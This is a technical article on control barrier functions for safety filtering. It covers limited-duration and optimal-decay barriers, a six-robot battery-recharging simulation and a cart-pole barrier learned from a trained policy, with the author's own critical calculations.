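Just above 0.5, the denominator is tiny and the limit is very loose. It tightens as x grows and reaches −0.5 at the edge of C_T. How soon the filter overrides the network therefore depends on how steep α is for positive arguments. The results for T = 1 and α(q) = max(0, aq) are:

| Slope a | Filter first acts at x = | Time of first action (seconds) | Time of exit from the safe set (seconds) |
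|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.69 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.71 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 0.609 | 0.80 | 1.96 |
| no filter | never | never | 1.10 |

A smaller slope makes the filter act sooner and delays the exit, but in every case the filter acts only after the state has passed 0.5. A slope of zero would not solve the problem, because the control would have to jump from +0.5 to −0.5 at x = 0.5, which a Lipschitz controller cannot do. Every run with a filter lasts longer than the one second that the theorem guarantees. The ordinary CBF filter with h = 0.25 − x² would have kept this state safe forever.

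The same problem can occur when B has no flat part, even though the filter can then detect the approach to 0.5. Take B(x) = x² with L = β = 1. The strongest inward push gives dB/dt = 2x² − |x|, which is at most x² throughout the safe set, so this B is also an LDCBF. Its starting set for T = 2 is |x| ≤ 0.368, which lies within the states that some control can keep safe forever. Let α(q) = max(0, 3q), and let the network again propose +0.5. At x = 0.368 the filter is already active, but it only requires u ≤ −x/2, which lets the state move outwards at x/2. The state passes 0.5 after 0.61 seconds and leaves the safe set exactly two seconds after leaving C_2.

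If α(q) = 3q for negative arguments as well and B is unchanged, B* is 0.203 and the filter stops the state at |x| = 0.45, where it stays safe forever. No permitted control satisfies this stricter inequality beyond |x| = 0.467, so B with this α is not an LDCBF, because the definition requires a permitted control that satisfies the inequality everywhere in O. But a state that starts within ±0.45 never gets that far. The system left the safe set in the earlier case because the designer had set α to zero for negative arguments. The actuator was strong enough to keep it inside.

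An engineer who knows a control-invariant set can avoid the loss by enforcing an ordinary CBF inside it. The LDCBF is meant for cases where no such set is known or none exists. There, the filter may take the machine out of a region where it could have stayed indefinitely, and nothing in the guarantee indicates when this happens.

### Loosening the rate but keeping the set invariant

An ordinary CBF inequality sometimes has no solution because α is too strict in the interior of the set, even though the set itself is control-invariant. Giving up the endless guarantee is then unnecessary. An *optimal-decay control barrier function* replaces the fixed rate with an adjustable one:

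dh/dt ≥ −ωα(h)

The filter chooses the multiplier ω together with the control at every instant, with a penalty for moving ω away from a preferred value. When h is positive, any control satisfies the inequality if ω is large enough. At the edge of the set, h is zero, so the right side is zero for every ω and Nagumo's condition still applies. By contrast, the LDCBF inequality with α = 0 for negative arguments lets the state leave C_T.

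Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* that this filter always has a solution when the state is strictly inside the set, even with limited inputs. They tested it on a simulated car approaching a slower one. The car in front drives at 16 metres per second, the gap starts at 100 metres, and the following car can brake at no more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The function h is the gap minus the distance the following car travels in 1.8 seconds at its current speed. When the following car started at 30 or 32 metres per second, the ordinary filter reached states where its inequality had no solution. The optimal-decay filter, with a heavy penalty on changing ω, still had solutions and kept h positive.

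With a penalty a million times lighter, the run from 32 metres per second became unsafe after about four seconds. A light penalty lets h fall quickly, so the car reaches the edge of the set too fast. By a simple calculation from Zeng and colleagues' parameters, full braking at the edge can stop h from falling only at speeds up to about 20.6 metres per second. The set h ≥ 0 also contains faster states, so it is not control-invariant for any choice of ω. As they acknowledge, a solution at every interior state does not guarantee that the system stays safe.

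Ong and colleagues later proved when the method guarantees safety. For a fixed controller, the set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if h satisfies the inequality for some non-negative ω, which may differ from state to state. The corresponding result for ordinary barrier functions needs an additional assumption, such as a bounded set. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) extends Ong and colleagues' result to safe sets defined by infinitely many constraints. An engineer can therefore verify an optimal-decay CBF without searching for α. According to *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026), it is enough to find a control at each boundary point that moves the state strictly inwards.

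Ong and colleagues further reduce the test to the boundary points where the control has no influence on h, but this shortcut assumes unlimited inputs. The control loses its influence on h = 1 − x² only at x = 0, which is not on the boundary, so h passes the shortened test. But with |u| ≤ 0.5, the state still crosses the boundary at x = 1. The function h = 0.16 − x² passes the full test with the real limits, because at x = 0.4 an input of −0.5 moves the state inwards. If the network again proposes +0.5 from x = 0, an optimal-decay filter built on this h may let the state approach 0.4 quickly, but at 0.4 it requires u ≤ −0.4, which stops the state from going further.

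Whether an engineer should use optimal decay or a finite horizon thus depends on why the inequality has no solution. In *On the Degree of Safety*, Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) distinguish *representational infeasibility*, where the set is control-invariant but h or α suits it badly, from *intrinsic infeasibility*, where the set is not control-invariant. A better h or α can fix representational infeasibility. They prove that if the infeasibility is intrinsic, no h describing the same set is a CBF with any α.

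A vehicle between two walls, approaching one of them too fast to stop, illustrates the intrinsic kind. When the filter's inequality first had no solution, doubling its rate constant let the filter find solutions again for a while, but the vehicle still hit the wall. Maximum braking from the start also failed, so the collision was unavoidable before any filter acted. The solution was to restrict the set to states from which the vehicle can still brake in time.

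Lin and colleagues also measure how far a set is from being control-invariant. At each boundary state, they compute the fraction of the actuator's strength needed to keep the state from leaving the set, then take the largest fraction. If it is at most 1, the set is control-invariant. For the small system and the set |x| ≤ r, this value is 2r. For the full safe set it is 2, so an engineer can get a control-invariant set by either doubling the actuator's strength or halving the set.

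The drifting system dx/dt = 1 + u has no control-invariant set. Its score is 2 however small the interval is, because at the right-hand edge the drift pushes outwards at 1 and the control can push back at only 0.5. Neither shrinking the interval nor using optimal decay helps. An endless guarantee would require an actuator twice as strong.

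## Six robots that must recharge: when a finite guarantee is enough

When a robot is away from its charger, its battery behaves much like the drifting system dx/dt = 1 + u, because the energy falls whatever the robot does. The robot can still work indefinitely if it always reaches a charger in time. Ohnishi and colleagues used this problem to show that limited-duration safety can be enough for a robot whose work has no planned end.

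### Coverage with a draining battery

In the simulation, six robots watch over an area in which some places matter more than others, a task called coverage control. Each robot is responsible for the points closer to it than to any other robot, and it moves towards the importance-weighted centre of that region. Each robot has its own charger and an energy level E, which is 1.0 when the battery is full and must stay above 0.55. A robot that comes within 0.05 of its charger stops there until E reaches 0.92, then goes back to work.

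The problem comes from earlier work with real robots. In 2018, Notomista, Ruf and Egerstedt, in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks using Control Barrier Functions*, looked for a way to keep any robot task going beyond the life of one battery charge. They used an ordinary control barrier function:

h = E − E_min − ρ(p)

Here p is the robot's position and ρ(p) is the energy it needs to drive from there to its charger. As long as h ≥ 0, the robot can reach its charger. The calculation of ρ assumes that the robot approaches the charger at a speed proportional to its distance, and that the battery drains at the highest measured rate. Six small wheeled robots then covered an arena of 130 by 90 centimetres for an hour. Each recharged at least once, for ten minutes, and all reached their chargers in time.

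Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, turned the task into a constraint. Their robots use as little control effort as possible, subject to a strict energy constraint and a coverage constraint that the filter may relax. They call this "trading task execution for survivability". They chose it because a controller optimised for one goal relies on a precise model, which is likely to become wrong over a long deployment. Ohnishi and colleagues also made coverage the softer requirement, but enforced the energy constraint with a limited-duration barrier function.

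### Energy used plus energy needed

The function is

B = (E_max − E) + ρ(p)

apart from a small correction near full charge. It adds the energy already used to the energy needed to get home. The simulation uses E_max = 1.0, E_min = 0.55 and L/β = 0.45, so the safe set, B < 0.45, contains the states with E > 0.55 + ρ. This is the condition h > 0 from the earlier work, and in fact h = 0.45 − B.

The battery drains by at most 0.01 per unit of time, so a full one takes at least 45 units to fall to the minimum. Ohnishi and colleagues chose T = 50 and β = 0.005, which gives the starting set

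B ≤ 0.45e^(−0.25) = 0.35, or E ≥ 0.65 + ρ

A robot in this set can drive home and arrive with at least 0.1 more energy than the minimum.

The filter assumes the worst-case drain, so it takes dB/dt to be 0.01 + dρ/dt. Outside the starting set, with α = 0, the LDCBF inequality becomes

dρ/dt ≤ 0.005B − 0.01

The right side is −0.00825 at the edge of the starting set and −0.00775 at the edge of the safe set. A robot outside the starting set must therefore lower ρ by about 0.008 per unit of time, which means driving towards its charger. Robots return home when their batteries are low because of this inequality, and the program contains no separate rule for it.

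The program does contain a rule that keeps a robot at the charger until E reaches 0.92. Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) point out in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* that an energy barrier alone would let a robot leave before its battery is full, so they added a second condition that drives the energy to its maximum.

### Why the robot reaches the charger first

Proposition 2 of Ohnishi and colleagues guarantees that a robot will reach the charger by the time its energy falls to the minimum if three conditions hold. First, the robot starts in the starting set with energy E₀. Second, T is longer than (E₀ − E_min)/0.01, the shortest time in which its battery could fall to the minimum. Third, its controller is sufficiently smooth and satisfies the inequality, with the worst-case drain, everywhere except at the charger and near full charge.

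The proof is easiest to follow for a battery that drains at exactly the worst-case rate. By the argument of the previous section, a robot that leaves the starting set stays in the safe set for at least 50 more units of time, as long as the filter is active. Every state in the safe set has more than the minimum energy, but this battery cannot stay above the minimum for 50 units. The filter must therefore stop acting before then, and it stops only at the charger, so the robot reaches the charger before its energy falls to the minimum.

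A real battery drains more slowly, but this does not let the robot arrive later. The filter still assumes a drain of 0.01, and because less energy has been used, B is smaller and the limit on dρ/dt is stricter. If B falls far enough for the robot to re-enter the starting set, the 50 units start again when it next leaves.

The same bound gives the latest possible arrival. The figures below are a calculation from the published parameters, for a robot that leaves the starting set and then returns as slowly as the filter allows:

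| Energy on leaving the starting set | Energy needed to get home (ρ) | Latest arrival (time units) | Energy on arrival, worst case | Time to minimum energy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 6.1 | 0.639 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 18.4 | 0.616 | 25 |
| 0.92 | 0.27 | 33.4 | 0.586 | 37 |

If T were only 40, a robot that left the starting set with an almost full battery could still have ρ = 0.05 to go when the guarantee ended. It would have just enough energy to get home, but the theorem would no longer ensure that it went there.

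### One successful run

In the simulation, the robots covered the area and left to charge when they needed to, and no battery fell to 0.55. Ohnishi and colleagues conclude from this that limited-duration safety is enough for long-term operation in some applications.

The evidence is a single simulation, with starting positions drawn from one fixed random seed. The simulated battery drained at 0.01E, more slowly than the proposition allows, so a robot that left its charger at 0.92 had about 51 units of time before reaching the minimum, compared with 37 in the worst case. The simulation therefore shows that the method works with some time to spare, but it does not test the worst case.

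The simulation did not involve learning either, since Ohnishi and colleagues wrote B by hand. They describe how an engineer could instead learn a similar function by assigning a cost close to zero while the energy is within its limits and at least one otherwise, but they did not try this on the robots.

They also assume, without checking, that the robots can always satisfy the inequality. Robots with limited speed cannot do so all the way to the charger. The theory requires ρ to be smooth and to be zero only at the charger, so ρ must flatten out as the robot approaches. Close to the charger, even top speed then lowers ρ too slowly for a robot with a low battery. Robots that dock at a distance of 0.05 can skip this last stretch. The formula of Notomista and colleagues also avoids the problem because it applies only outside the docking distance, where it still has a slope.

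### Renewing the guarantee

Proposition 2 covers only the trip to the charger and assumes that the battery gains no energy there. Indefinite operation therefore depends on recharging. At the charger ρ is zero, so B = 1 − E. A robot that arrives with an energy of 0.586 has B = 0.414, which is outside the starting set. It re-enters the set when its energy passes 0.65, and it leaves the charger with an energy of 0.92 and B = 0.08. A new guarantee of 50 units then applies, counted from the next time the robot leaves the starting set. In the system dx/dt = x + u, by contrast, the guarantee can never be renewed once the state is beyond 0.5.

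Charging to 0.65 would satisfy the proof, but the robot would have to turn back as soon as it left. Charging to 0.92 lets B rise by 0.27 before the robot has to return. If the trip out uses as much charge as the trip back, the robot can go as far as ρ = 0.135, or 13.5 units of driving at the worst-case drain.

The older barrier h would let the robot go further, to ρ = 0.185. But at the edge of the safe set, h requires ρ to fall by the full 0.01 per unit of time, the rate a robot achieves if it drives home exactly as ρ assumes. The limited-duration condition requires only about 80 percent of that rate. A finite guarantee was therefore not the only option in this problem. It requires less motor effort but reduces the robot's range by about a quarter.

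Control theorists have since studied the same pattern, which they call *recurrence*. A set is recurrent with period τ if the state may leave it but always returns within τ. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) uses this to prove safety forever from a set that is not invariant. If the state always returns to the set within τ of leaving it, and cannot reach the unsafe region in that time, the system never becomes unsafe.

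The formal condition is too weak for this argument. It excludes only states from which *every* control leads to the unsafe region within τ, so a trajectory could still pass through that region and return on time. The argument requires that every control the system might use keeps it out of the unsafe region for τ. An LDCBF filter keeps the system out for at least T after it leaves the starting set. If the system also returns to the starting set within T each time, it stays safe forever.

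The LDCBF inequality forces this return in the battery problem because B includes the energy used, which keeps rising until the robot charges. It does not force a return in general. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to force one when the function has no term like the energy used. It proves that a system can keep returning to a closed set within T if and only if, from every state in the set, some control brings it back once within T. Its filter ensures that a fallback controller can still reach the set and starts a clock when the state leaves.

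A test of the method used a simulated racing drone that must see one of seven beacons at least every 6 seconds. The fallback controller needs 2.2 seconds to bring a beacon into view, so the clock triggers a switch to it once the drone has gone 3.8 seconds without seeing one. This happened twice, and the drone still flew through both gates. The method guarantees that a beacon comes back into view, but not that the drone stays safe until then. A limited-duration barrier could add that safety guarantee.

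### Three ways to lose a robot

The assumed maximum drain may be too low. Suppose the true drain is 0.012 and a robot leaves the starting set with energy 0.92. If it lowers ρ only as fast as the filter requires, its energy reaches the minimum after 30.8 units of time, with ρ = 0.026 still to go. Driving home at the speed that ρ assumes would have taken only 27 units, but the filter allowed the robot to drive too slowly because it was using the wrong drain. For this robot, an error of up to about 9 percent would have done no harm, because T is longer than it needs to be.

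The estimate ρ may also be too low, for example because an obstacle blocks the direct route or the robot drives into a headwind. The proof requires that ρ be zero only at the charger and that the robot can lower ρ fast enough, but ρ doesn't have to equal the energy the robot actually needs to get there. If the robot needs 20 percent more energy than ρ, it can still lower ρ by 0.0083 per unit of time, which is just enough. If it needs 50 percent more, the inequality has no solution at the edge of the starting set. A robot that leaves for the charger from there with an energy of 0.92 then needs more than 40 units of time to arrive, but in the worst case its battery reaches the minimum after 37. *Multi-robot energy autonomy with wind and constrained resources* (2021) accounts for air drag and a known, constant wind when it calculates whether a robot has enough energy.

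A robot can also reach its charger on time but be unable to charge. Proposition 2 still holds, but the robot does not return to the starting set, so its guarantee is not renewed. If the charger stays blocked, the filter only delays failure. The robot in the last row of the table could wait only 3.6 units of time before its energy reached the minimum.

Ohnishi and colleagues avoid queues by giving each robot its own charger. Naveed, Dang and colleagues (2024) say in *meSch* that most earlier work on teams with fixed charging stations assumes either one charger per robot or a station that can charge several robots at once. Their method schedules a team that shares one charger, which may be moving. It repeatedly sorts the robots by remaining flight time. Each robot must have enough to last until the next check, wait while every robot ahead of it charges and gets clear, and fly to the charger.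 If any robot fails this test, the one with the least flight time goes to charge immediately, even if its own battery would let it continue. When the charger's position is uncertain, each robot also reserves enough energy to search for the charger at the far edge of a region that contains it with 95 percent probability.

These waiting reserves would use up much of the battery in the six-robot problem. If a charging session took 20 units of time, a robot would need to reserve 0.2 of its usable 0.45 for each robot ahead of it in the queue. The third robot in line would have 0.05 left for all its work and the trip home.

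## A cart and pole: learning the function from a trained policy

For the six robots, Ohnishi and colleagues could write B by hand, because the energy left in a battery shows how close a robot is to failure. No single measurement shows this for a pole balanced on a moving cart. Whether the cart can still catch the pole depends on the pole's angle and rate of fall, the cart's speed and the strength of the motor. For systems like this, they learn B from a policy that can already do the task for a while.

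### The exit time of any policy

Choose a running cost ℓ that is below L inside the safe set and at least L outside it. Run a policy φ from the state x until it leaves the safe set at the exit time T_e, and from then on charge L per second forever. The discounted total is

V(x) = ∫ e^(−βt) ℓ(x(t)) dt + (L/β)e^(−βT_e), with the integral running from 0 to T_e

If ℓ is zero inside the safe set, only the second term remains, and V is a discounted exit time.

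Over a very short time, the system pays a little running cost and moves to a state whose value counts slightly less. Balancing these gives the continuous-time Bellman equation, which holds throughout the safe set if V has a continuous gradient there:

βV = ∇V · (f + gφ) + ℓ

∇V · (f + gφ) is the rate at which V changes under φ. It equals βV − ℓ, which is at most βV because the cost ℓ is never negative. The LDCBF inequality requires a permitted control that keeps the growth of B within this limit, and φ provides one at every safe state. V is therefore an LDCBF for any T that leaves at least one state in the starting set.

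This argument also works for a poor policy. In the small system dx/dt = x + u, the policy that never pushes leaves the safe set after ln(1/|x|) seconds. With L = β = 2, its value function is V = x², which is an LDCBF even though the policy does not stabilise the system. The policy's starting set for one second is |x| ≤ 0.368, compared with |x| ≤ 0.684 for the strongest push. Outside the smaller set, the LDCBF inequality reduces to xu ≤ 0 when α is zero for negative arguments. The filter then blocks every outward push and allows everything else, so the system does at least as well as it would with no control.

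Related methods place stronger requirements on the policy. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that a large enough penalty for failure makes every optimal controller safe, which helps only if training finds an optimal one. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of 1 for each safe time step and ends the run at the first failure. With a discount factor of γ per step, a state that must fail after k steps has an optimal value of (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), and a state that can stay safe forever has 1/(1 − γ). The difference, γ^k/(1 − γ), is again a discounted exit time, counted in steps.

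Tan and colleagues then assume that every doomed state fails within some fixed number of steps H. This leaves a gap between the values of doomed states and those of states that can stay safe. A threshold placed in the gap turns the value function into an ordinary CBF, whose guarantee has no time limit. A wide gap allows for large errors. With H = 10 and γ = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100, and by their formula a threshold still fits with an error of up to about 45.

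They expect the assumption to hold for systems with reasonably strong actuators, but it fails for the small system. A state at 0.5001 is doomed, yet it can last 8.5 seconds, and this time grows without limit as the state approaches 0.5. The values of the doomed states therefore rise all the way to those of the safe ones, leaving no gap. A pole close to the largest angle from which the motor can recover it probably behaves the same way. An LDCBF needs no gap, because it only separates states that last at least T from the rest.

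### Allowing for errors in the learned function

Training produces an approximation V̂, which satisfies the Bellman equation only roughly. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a similar function, the discounted probability of future failure, and its safety result assumes that the trained function is exact. Theorem 2 of Ohnishi and colleagues replaces that assumption with a correction. It starts from the running cost that V̂ implies:

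ℓ̂ = βV̂ − ∇V̂ · (f + gφ)

For an exact function, ℓ̂ equals the true cost ℓ, and for a learned one, the difference between them is the residual. The engineer finds a constant c ≥ 0 such that ℓ̂ + c is non-negative at every state in the safe set, and adds c/β to the learned function:

V̂_c = V̂ + c/β

Under φ, this new function grows at the rate βV̂_c − (ℓ̂ + c), which is at most βV̂_c, so the inequality holds again. The learned function may also be too low at some unsafe states. The theorem therefore replaces L with L̂, the smallest value of βV̂_c at any unsafe state in a bounded region around the safe set. Every state in the region with V̂_c below L̂/β is then certain to be safe. If the starting set

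V̂_c ≤ (L̂/β)e^(−βT)

contains at least one state, V̂_c is an LDCBF for the time T.

A larger c makes the starting set smaller, and beyond some T nothing remains of it. Let m_in be β times the minimum of V̂ inside the safe set, and m_out be β times its minimum outside. The longest horizon that the theorem can certify is then

T_max = (1/β) ln((m_out + c)/(m_in + c))

This formula follows from Theorem 2 in one line, but neither it nor the horizons calculated from it below appear in the work of Ohnishi and colleagues.

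In the small system, a slight error in the learned function can greatly shorten the horizon that can be certified. Suppose a network learns V̂ = 0.9x² + 0.1x⁴ instead of the exact V = x² for the idle policy. The two functions differ by at most 0.025 within the safe set, where V ranges from 0 to 1. But the implied cost is −0.2x⁴, so c has to be 0.2. The longest certifiable horizon is then 1.2 seconds, whereas the exact function has a starting set for every T. The effect is smaller at T = 0.5, where the starting set shrinks only from 0.607 to 0.572. The residual depends on the slopes of V̂ as well as its values, so a network can fit the values well and still need a large correction.

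In the cart-pole experiment, the running cost is 0.1 until the pole falls and 1.0 afterwards, and β is about 0.1. For a policy that balances the pole forever, the exact function has m_in = 0.1 and m_out = 1. The table uses these values and varies only c. Its last column shows how long a policy must keep the pole up from its best state to certify T = 5 seconds.

| Correction c | Longest certifiable horizon (seconds) | Survival needed for T = 5 (seconds) |
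|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 5.75 |
| 0.05 | 19.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.2 | 13.9 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 20.8 |

Even without any error, the horizon is limited to 23 seconds, because the running cost of 0.1 while the pole is still up makes the best state look slightly dangerous. For this reason, Ohnishi and colleagues recommend a large L and a running cost close to zero inside the safe set. But the running cost also leaves room for error. The implied cost only has to stay above −c, so a function whose implied cost is too low by 0.1 still has c = 0, and the values of c in the table measure only the error beyond that. Raising L from 1 to 10 would extend the 13.9 seconds to 35 if c stayed at 0.2, but c would probably increase, since a function that has to rise ten times as high is likely to have larger errors.

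### Finding a proven c

Like ε for an ordinary CBF, c must be proved over the whole safe set. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) proves bounds of this kind for undiscounted value functions. As in Theorem 2, only errors in one direction can invalidate the certificate. Liu trained a network with 400 hidden units on an inverted pendulum with two state variables. A verification program proved in 132 seconds, on one data-centre graphics processor, that the residual never exceeds 0.022 percent of the running cost. If an engineer could prove a similar bound for a discounted function, c would be zero, because the implied cost could never become negative.

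Liu also shows why undiscounted functions need a bound on the residual relative to the running cost. In his counterexample, the residual can be made arbitrarily small at every state, yet its total along a trajectory is infinite, because the trajectory takes infinitely long to settle and the residual shrinks too slowly. With discounting, a residual of at most c adds up to no more than c/β over all future time, which is the amount Theorem 2 adds to V̂.

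A fixed horizon also keeps the total error finite. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of a learned reachability function by its error at the end time plus the largest residual multiplied by the time remaining. For a double integrator with a one-second horizon and a 16-neuron network, the solver proved an error bound of 0.30 in 23 minutes. Two further successful rounds tightened the bound to 0.243, the last of which took 92 minutes. At a target of 0.219, the solver found a violation that further training could not remove.

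Bounding c would be harder for a cart-pole because it has four state variables. Training a value network purely by minimising its residual is also challenging, according to Wang and colleagues. A newer variant also fits the network to values from a controller that plans ahead, so that errors accumulate less over the horizon.

### Learning from a balancing policy

The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The control is a horizontal force on the cart. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), which uses the cart-pole as its running example, limits both the position and the angle. Ohnishi and colleagues limited only the angle when they learned their barrier function.

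The simulated cart could travel 3.8 units either way from the centre of its track. The researchers first trained a balancing policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method that trains one network to choose controls and another to estimate the long-term result. After 80 training episodes of up to three seconds, the policy kept the pole up throughout ten trials of ten seconds each.

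They then trained a separate network to estimate that policy's discounted cost. The pole counted as fallen once the cosine of its angle dropped below 0.2, which is about 78 degrees from upright. Training took 200 episodes of half a second each. Episodes began at angles of up to 86 degrees, and they multiplied the simulator's usual starting speeds by 100 for the cart and 200 for the pole. The training data therefore included many states that a balancing policy would never reach on its own.

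The network received the sine of the angle and the two speeds. Without the cart's position, it cannot represent the ends of the track. It also cannot distinguish a pole leaning at 10 degrees from one hanging at 170 degrees, because both angles have the same sine. Theorem 2 can still apply if the bounded region ends soon after the pole has fallen. If the region included hanging poles, m_out could be no larger than m_in, and the theorem could not certify any horizon.

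Ohnishi and colleagues plotted the learned function for a cart at rest, and its values are far from exact. For a policy that balances the pole forever, the exact function ranges from 1 at its best states to 10 where the pole has fallen. The plotted scale runs from 4.8 to 14.2, so the network's values are almost five times too high at the best states and about 40 percent too high at some bad ones.

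Errors in this direction are safe but shorten the horizon that can be certified. If 4.8 is the lowest value at any cart speed, m_in is 0.48 instead of 0.1. With m_out at its exact value of 1, the longest certifiable horizon falls from 23 seconds to 7.3, before any correction. A five-second guarantee would then require c to be at most 0.32.

The balancing policy's perfect score gives no information about these errors. Tan and colleagues found the same problem after training for two million steps on another simulated cart-pole. Their plain network produced a policy that scored 493, close to a better network's 500, but the barrier conditions held at only 48 percent of the sampled states. When they used the plain network to filter random controls, the average score was about 9. They also could not tell from the training error which networks made good barriers.

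Two changes helped. One limited the network's output to the range of the exact values, which would also have ruled out Ohnishi and colleagues' values above 10. The other trained the network directly on unsafe states, where the correct value is known. Ordinary training rarely reaches those states because each run ends at the first failure. Still, the best network did not keep every run safe. Tan and colleagues tested for an endless barrier, a stricter condition than an LDCBF has to meet, so the 48 percent does not apply directly to LDCBFs.

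### Less than the promised five seconds

Ohnishi and colleagues tested their learned function by filtering controls that take no account of the pole. They set T to 5 seconds and α(q) to max(0, aq), and stopped each run after ten seconds:

| Proposed control | Slope a | Average time until the pole fell (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 | 10 (the maximum) |
| Random | 3 | 5.58 |
| Constant full push | 0.1 | 4.73 |

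The pole never fell under random control with the smaller slope. Ohnishi and colleagues do not give a time for random control without the filter, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A constant push is a harder test because it always drives the cart the same way, whereas random pushes partly cancel out.

They describe 4.73 seconds as sufficiently close to 5, and it is a respectable time for a controller that pushes blindly in one direction. But the theorem guarantees at least five seconds from every state in the starting set, and an average of 4.73 means that at least one run ended sooner. The shortfall is larger for runs that began near the function's lowest value. If c is zero and L̂ equals L, a calculation from the plotted minimum shows that the inequality keeps such runs safe for at least 7.1 seconds with a = 0.1 and at least 5.7 seconds with a = 3. Even the lower figure is slightly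 above the measured average of 5.58 seconds.

At least one of the theorem's conditions must therefore have failed. Ohnishi and colleagues do not report a value of c or L̂ for the cart-pole or say whether its runs began in the starting set, although they confirm that the six robots began there. If they used the learned function without the correction, the balancing policy itself might violate the inequality at some states, and the filter might find no permitted control there.

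The filter also used a frictionless model of the cart-pole, and c does not cover the resulting error unless the engineer adds a bound on it to the residual. There is a smaller mismatch because the theorem assumes continuous control, while the simulation advances in steps of 0.01 seconds.

Ohnishi and colleagues used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The resulting function consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, so in principle it lacks the continuous gradient that the theorem requires. Assigning a slope to the edges does not help, because the slope still jumps there. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) criticises an earlier verification method for the same mismatch.

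This problem has known remedies. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a version of Nagumo's theorem for sets with sharp edges, and checks each flat piece and each place where pieces meet. The same idea should work for an LDCBF if the filter enforces the inequality with the slope of every piece that meets at the current state. Smooth units, such as the sine functions in the network of Solanki and colleagues, are a simpler remedy. The sharp edges are easier to deal with than the missing bounds on c and friction.

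### Moving the cart without dropping the pole

For the second task, Ohnishi and colleagues required the cart to finish at least 1.8 units left of centre without letting the pole fall. To move left, the cart first has to let the pole lean left, so a policy trained only to balance has to become less conservative.

They trained this task with DDPG, once with the learned LDCBF and once without, and started both versions from the balancing policy. Each training episode lasted at most three seconds. The table shows the share of ten trials that succeeded after each number of episodes:

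| Episodes | With LDCBF | Without LDCBF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 12 to 15 | 1.0 | 0 |

The difference is large, but the comparison favours the LDCBF. Ohnishi and colleagues chose the training settings so that DDPG with the LDCBF would succeed within 15 episodes. They report finding no settings that let DDPG succeed in that time without it, but they do not describe how widely they searched. Fifteen episodes are at most 45 seconds of simulated driving, and DDPG alone might have learned the task later. The experiment shows that the barrier function speeds up learning in this setup, but the task may not require one.

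The LDCBF also constrained the controls less strictly here than in the tests with random pushes. Training penalized controls that violate the inequality, but no filter corrected them. Training could therefore produce a policy that violates the inequality where the reward outweighs the penalty, so Theorem 1 does not apply to the result. The drop to 0.7 after episode 10 means that three of ten trials failed, when all ten had succeeded just before.

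A stricter method can be used for policies whose output is linear in their adjustable parameters. The LDCBF inequality at each sampled state then becomes a linear constraint on those parameters, and after each training step the program can move the parameters to the nearest values that satisfy every constraint. Ohnishi and colleagues describe this method but did not use it in the experiment. The method does not check the states between the samples.

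### Tasks that end before T

The cart only has to move to one side, so a guarantee of a few seconds can cover the whole task. The balancing policy is then good enough for moving the cart, in Ohnishi and colleagues' sense, if every run starts in C_T. Episodes last at most three seconds, so a T of 5 seconds would easily cover them. It is less certain that every run starts in C_T, because the runs began with the pole leaning at up to 29 degrees, and Ohnishi and colleagues do not report whether C_T includes those states.

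Whether a policy is good enough depends on the task. With the costs in this experiment, even an exact function for a perfect balancing policy certifies no more than 23 seconds. A 30-second task would need a lower running cost, a larger L or a smaller β. A longer T also requires the pole to start closer to upright.

The LDCBF inequality limits danger but does not ensure that the task progresses. A filter might hold the pole so close to upright that the cart crosses the track slowly or never arrives. The engineer therefore has to measure completion time with the filter running, because the unfiltered policy's time may underestimate it.

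If the machine keeps operating after the task, its state at the end matters too. Suppose B is an exact discounted exit time with zero running cost inside the safe set, and the task takes τ seconds. By the argument behind Theorem 1, B is then at most (L/β)e^(−β(T − τ)) when the task ends, so the original policy could keep the system safe for at least T − τ more seconds. For example, after a three-second move under a five-second guarantee, the balancing policy could take over and keep the pole up for at least two more seconds.

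Two seconds may not be enough for a full recovery. If every doomed state fails within a known time, as Tan and colleagues assume, the engineer can guarantee that the pole is recoverable when the task ends by choosing T so that T − τ is longer than that time. If doomed states can last indefinitely, as they can in the small system, no finite T gives that guarantee. The guarantee is unnecessary if the cart only has to deliver the pole to someone who catches it.

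## A simulated F-16 and two quadcopters: learning a barrier meant to hold forever

So and colleagues also learn a barrier by evaluating a policy, but theirs is meant to keep the system safe with no time limit. Their policy neural control barrier function uses only the worst moment in the future, rather than adding up a discounted cost over the whole future as Ohnishi and colleagues' value function does. They tested it on simulated systems, including an F-16 fighter jet, and on two real quadcopters.

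### Scoring the worst moment

Let w(x) be a score that is positive at forbidden states and negative at safe ones, such as minus the distance to the nearest forbidden state. (So and colleagues write h for this score, but the h of the earlier sections has the opposite sign.) For a fixed policy π, the maximum-over-time value function is

V(x) = sup w(x(t)), over all t ≥ 0

Here sup means the highest value the score reaches or approaches. If V(x) ≤ 0, a system that starts at x stays safe forever under the policy.

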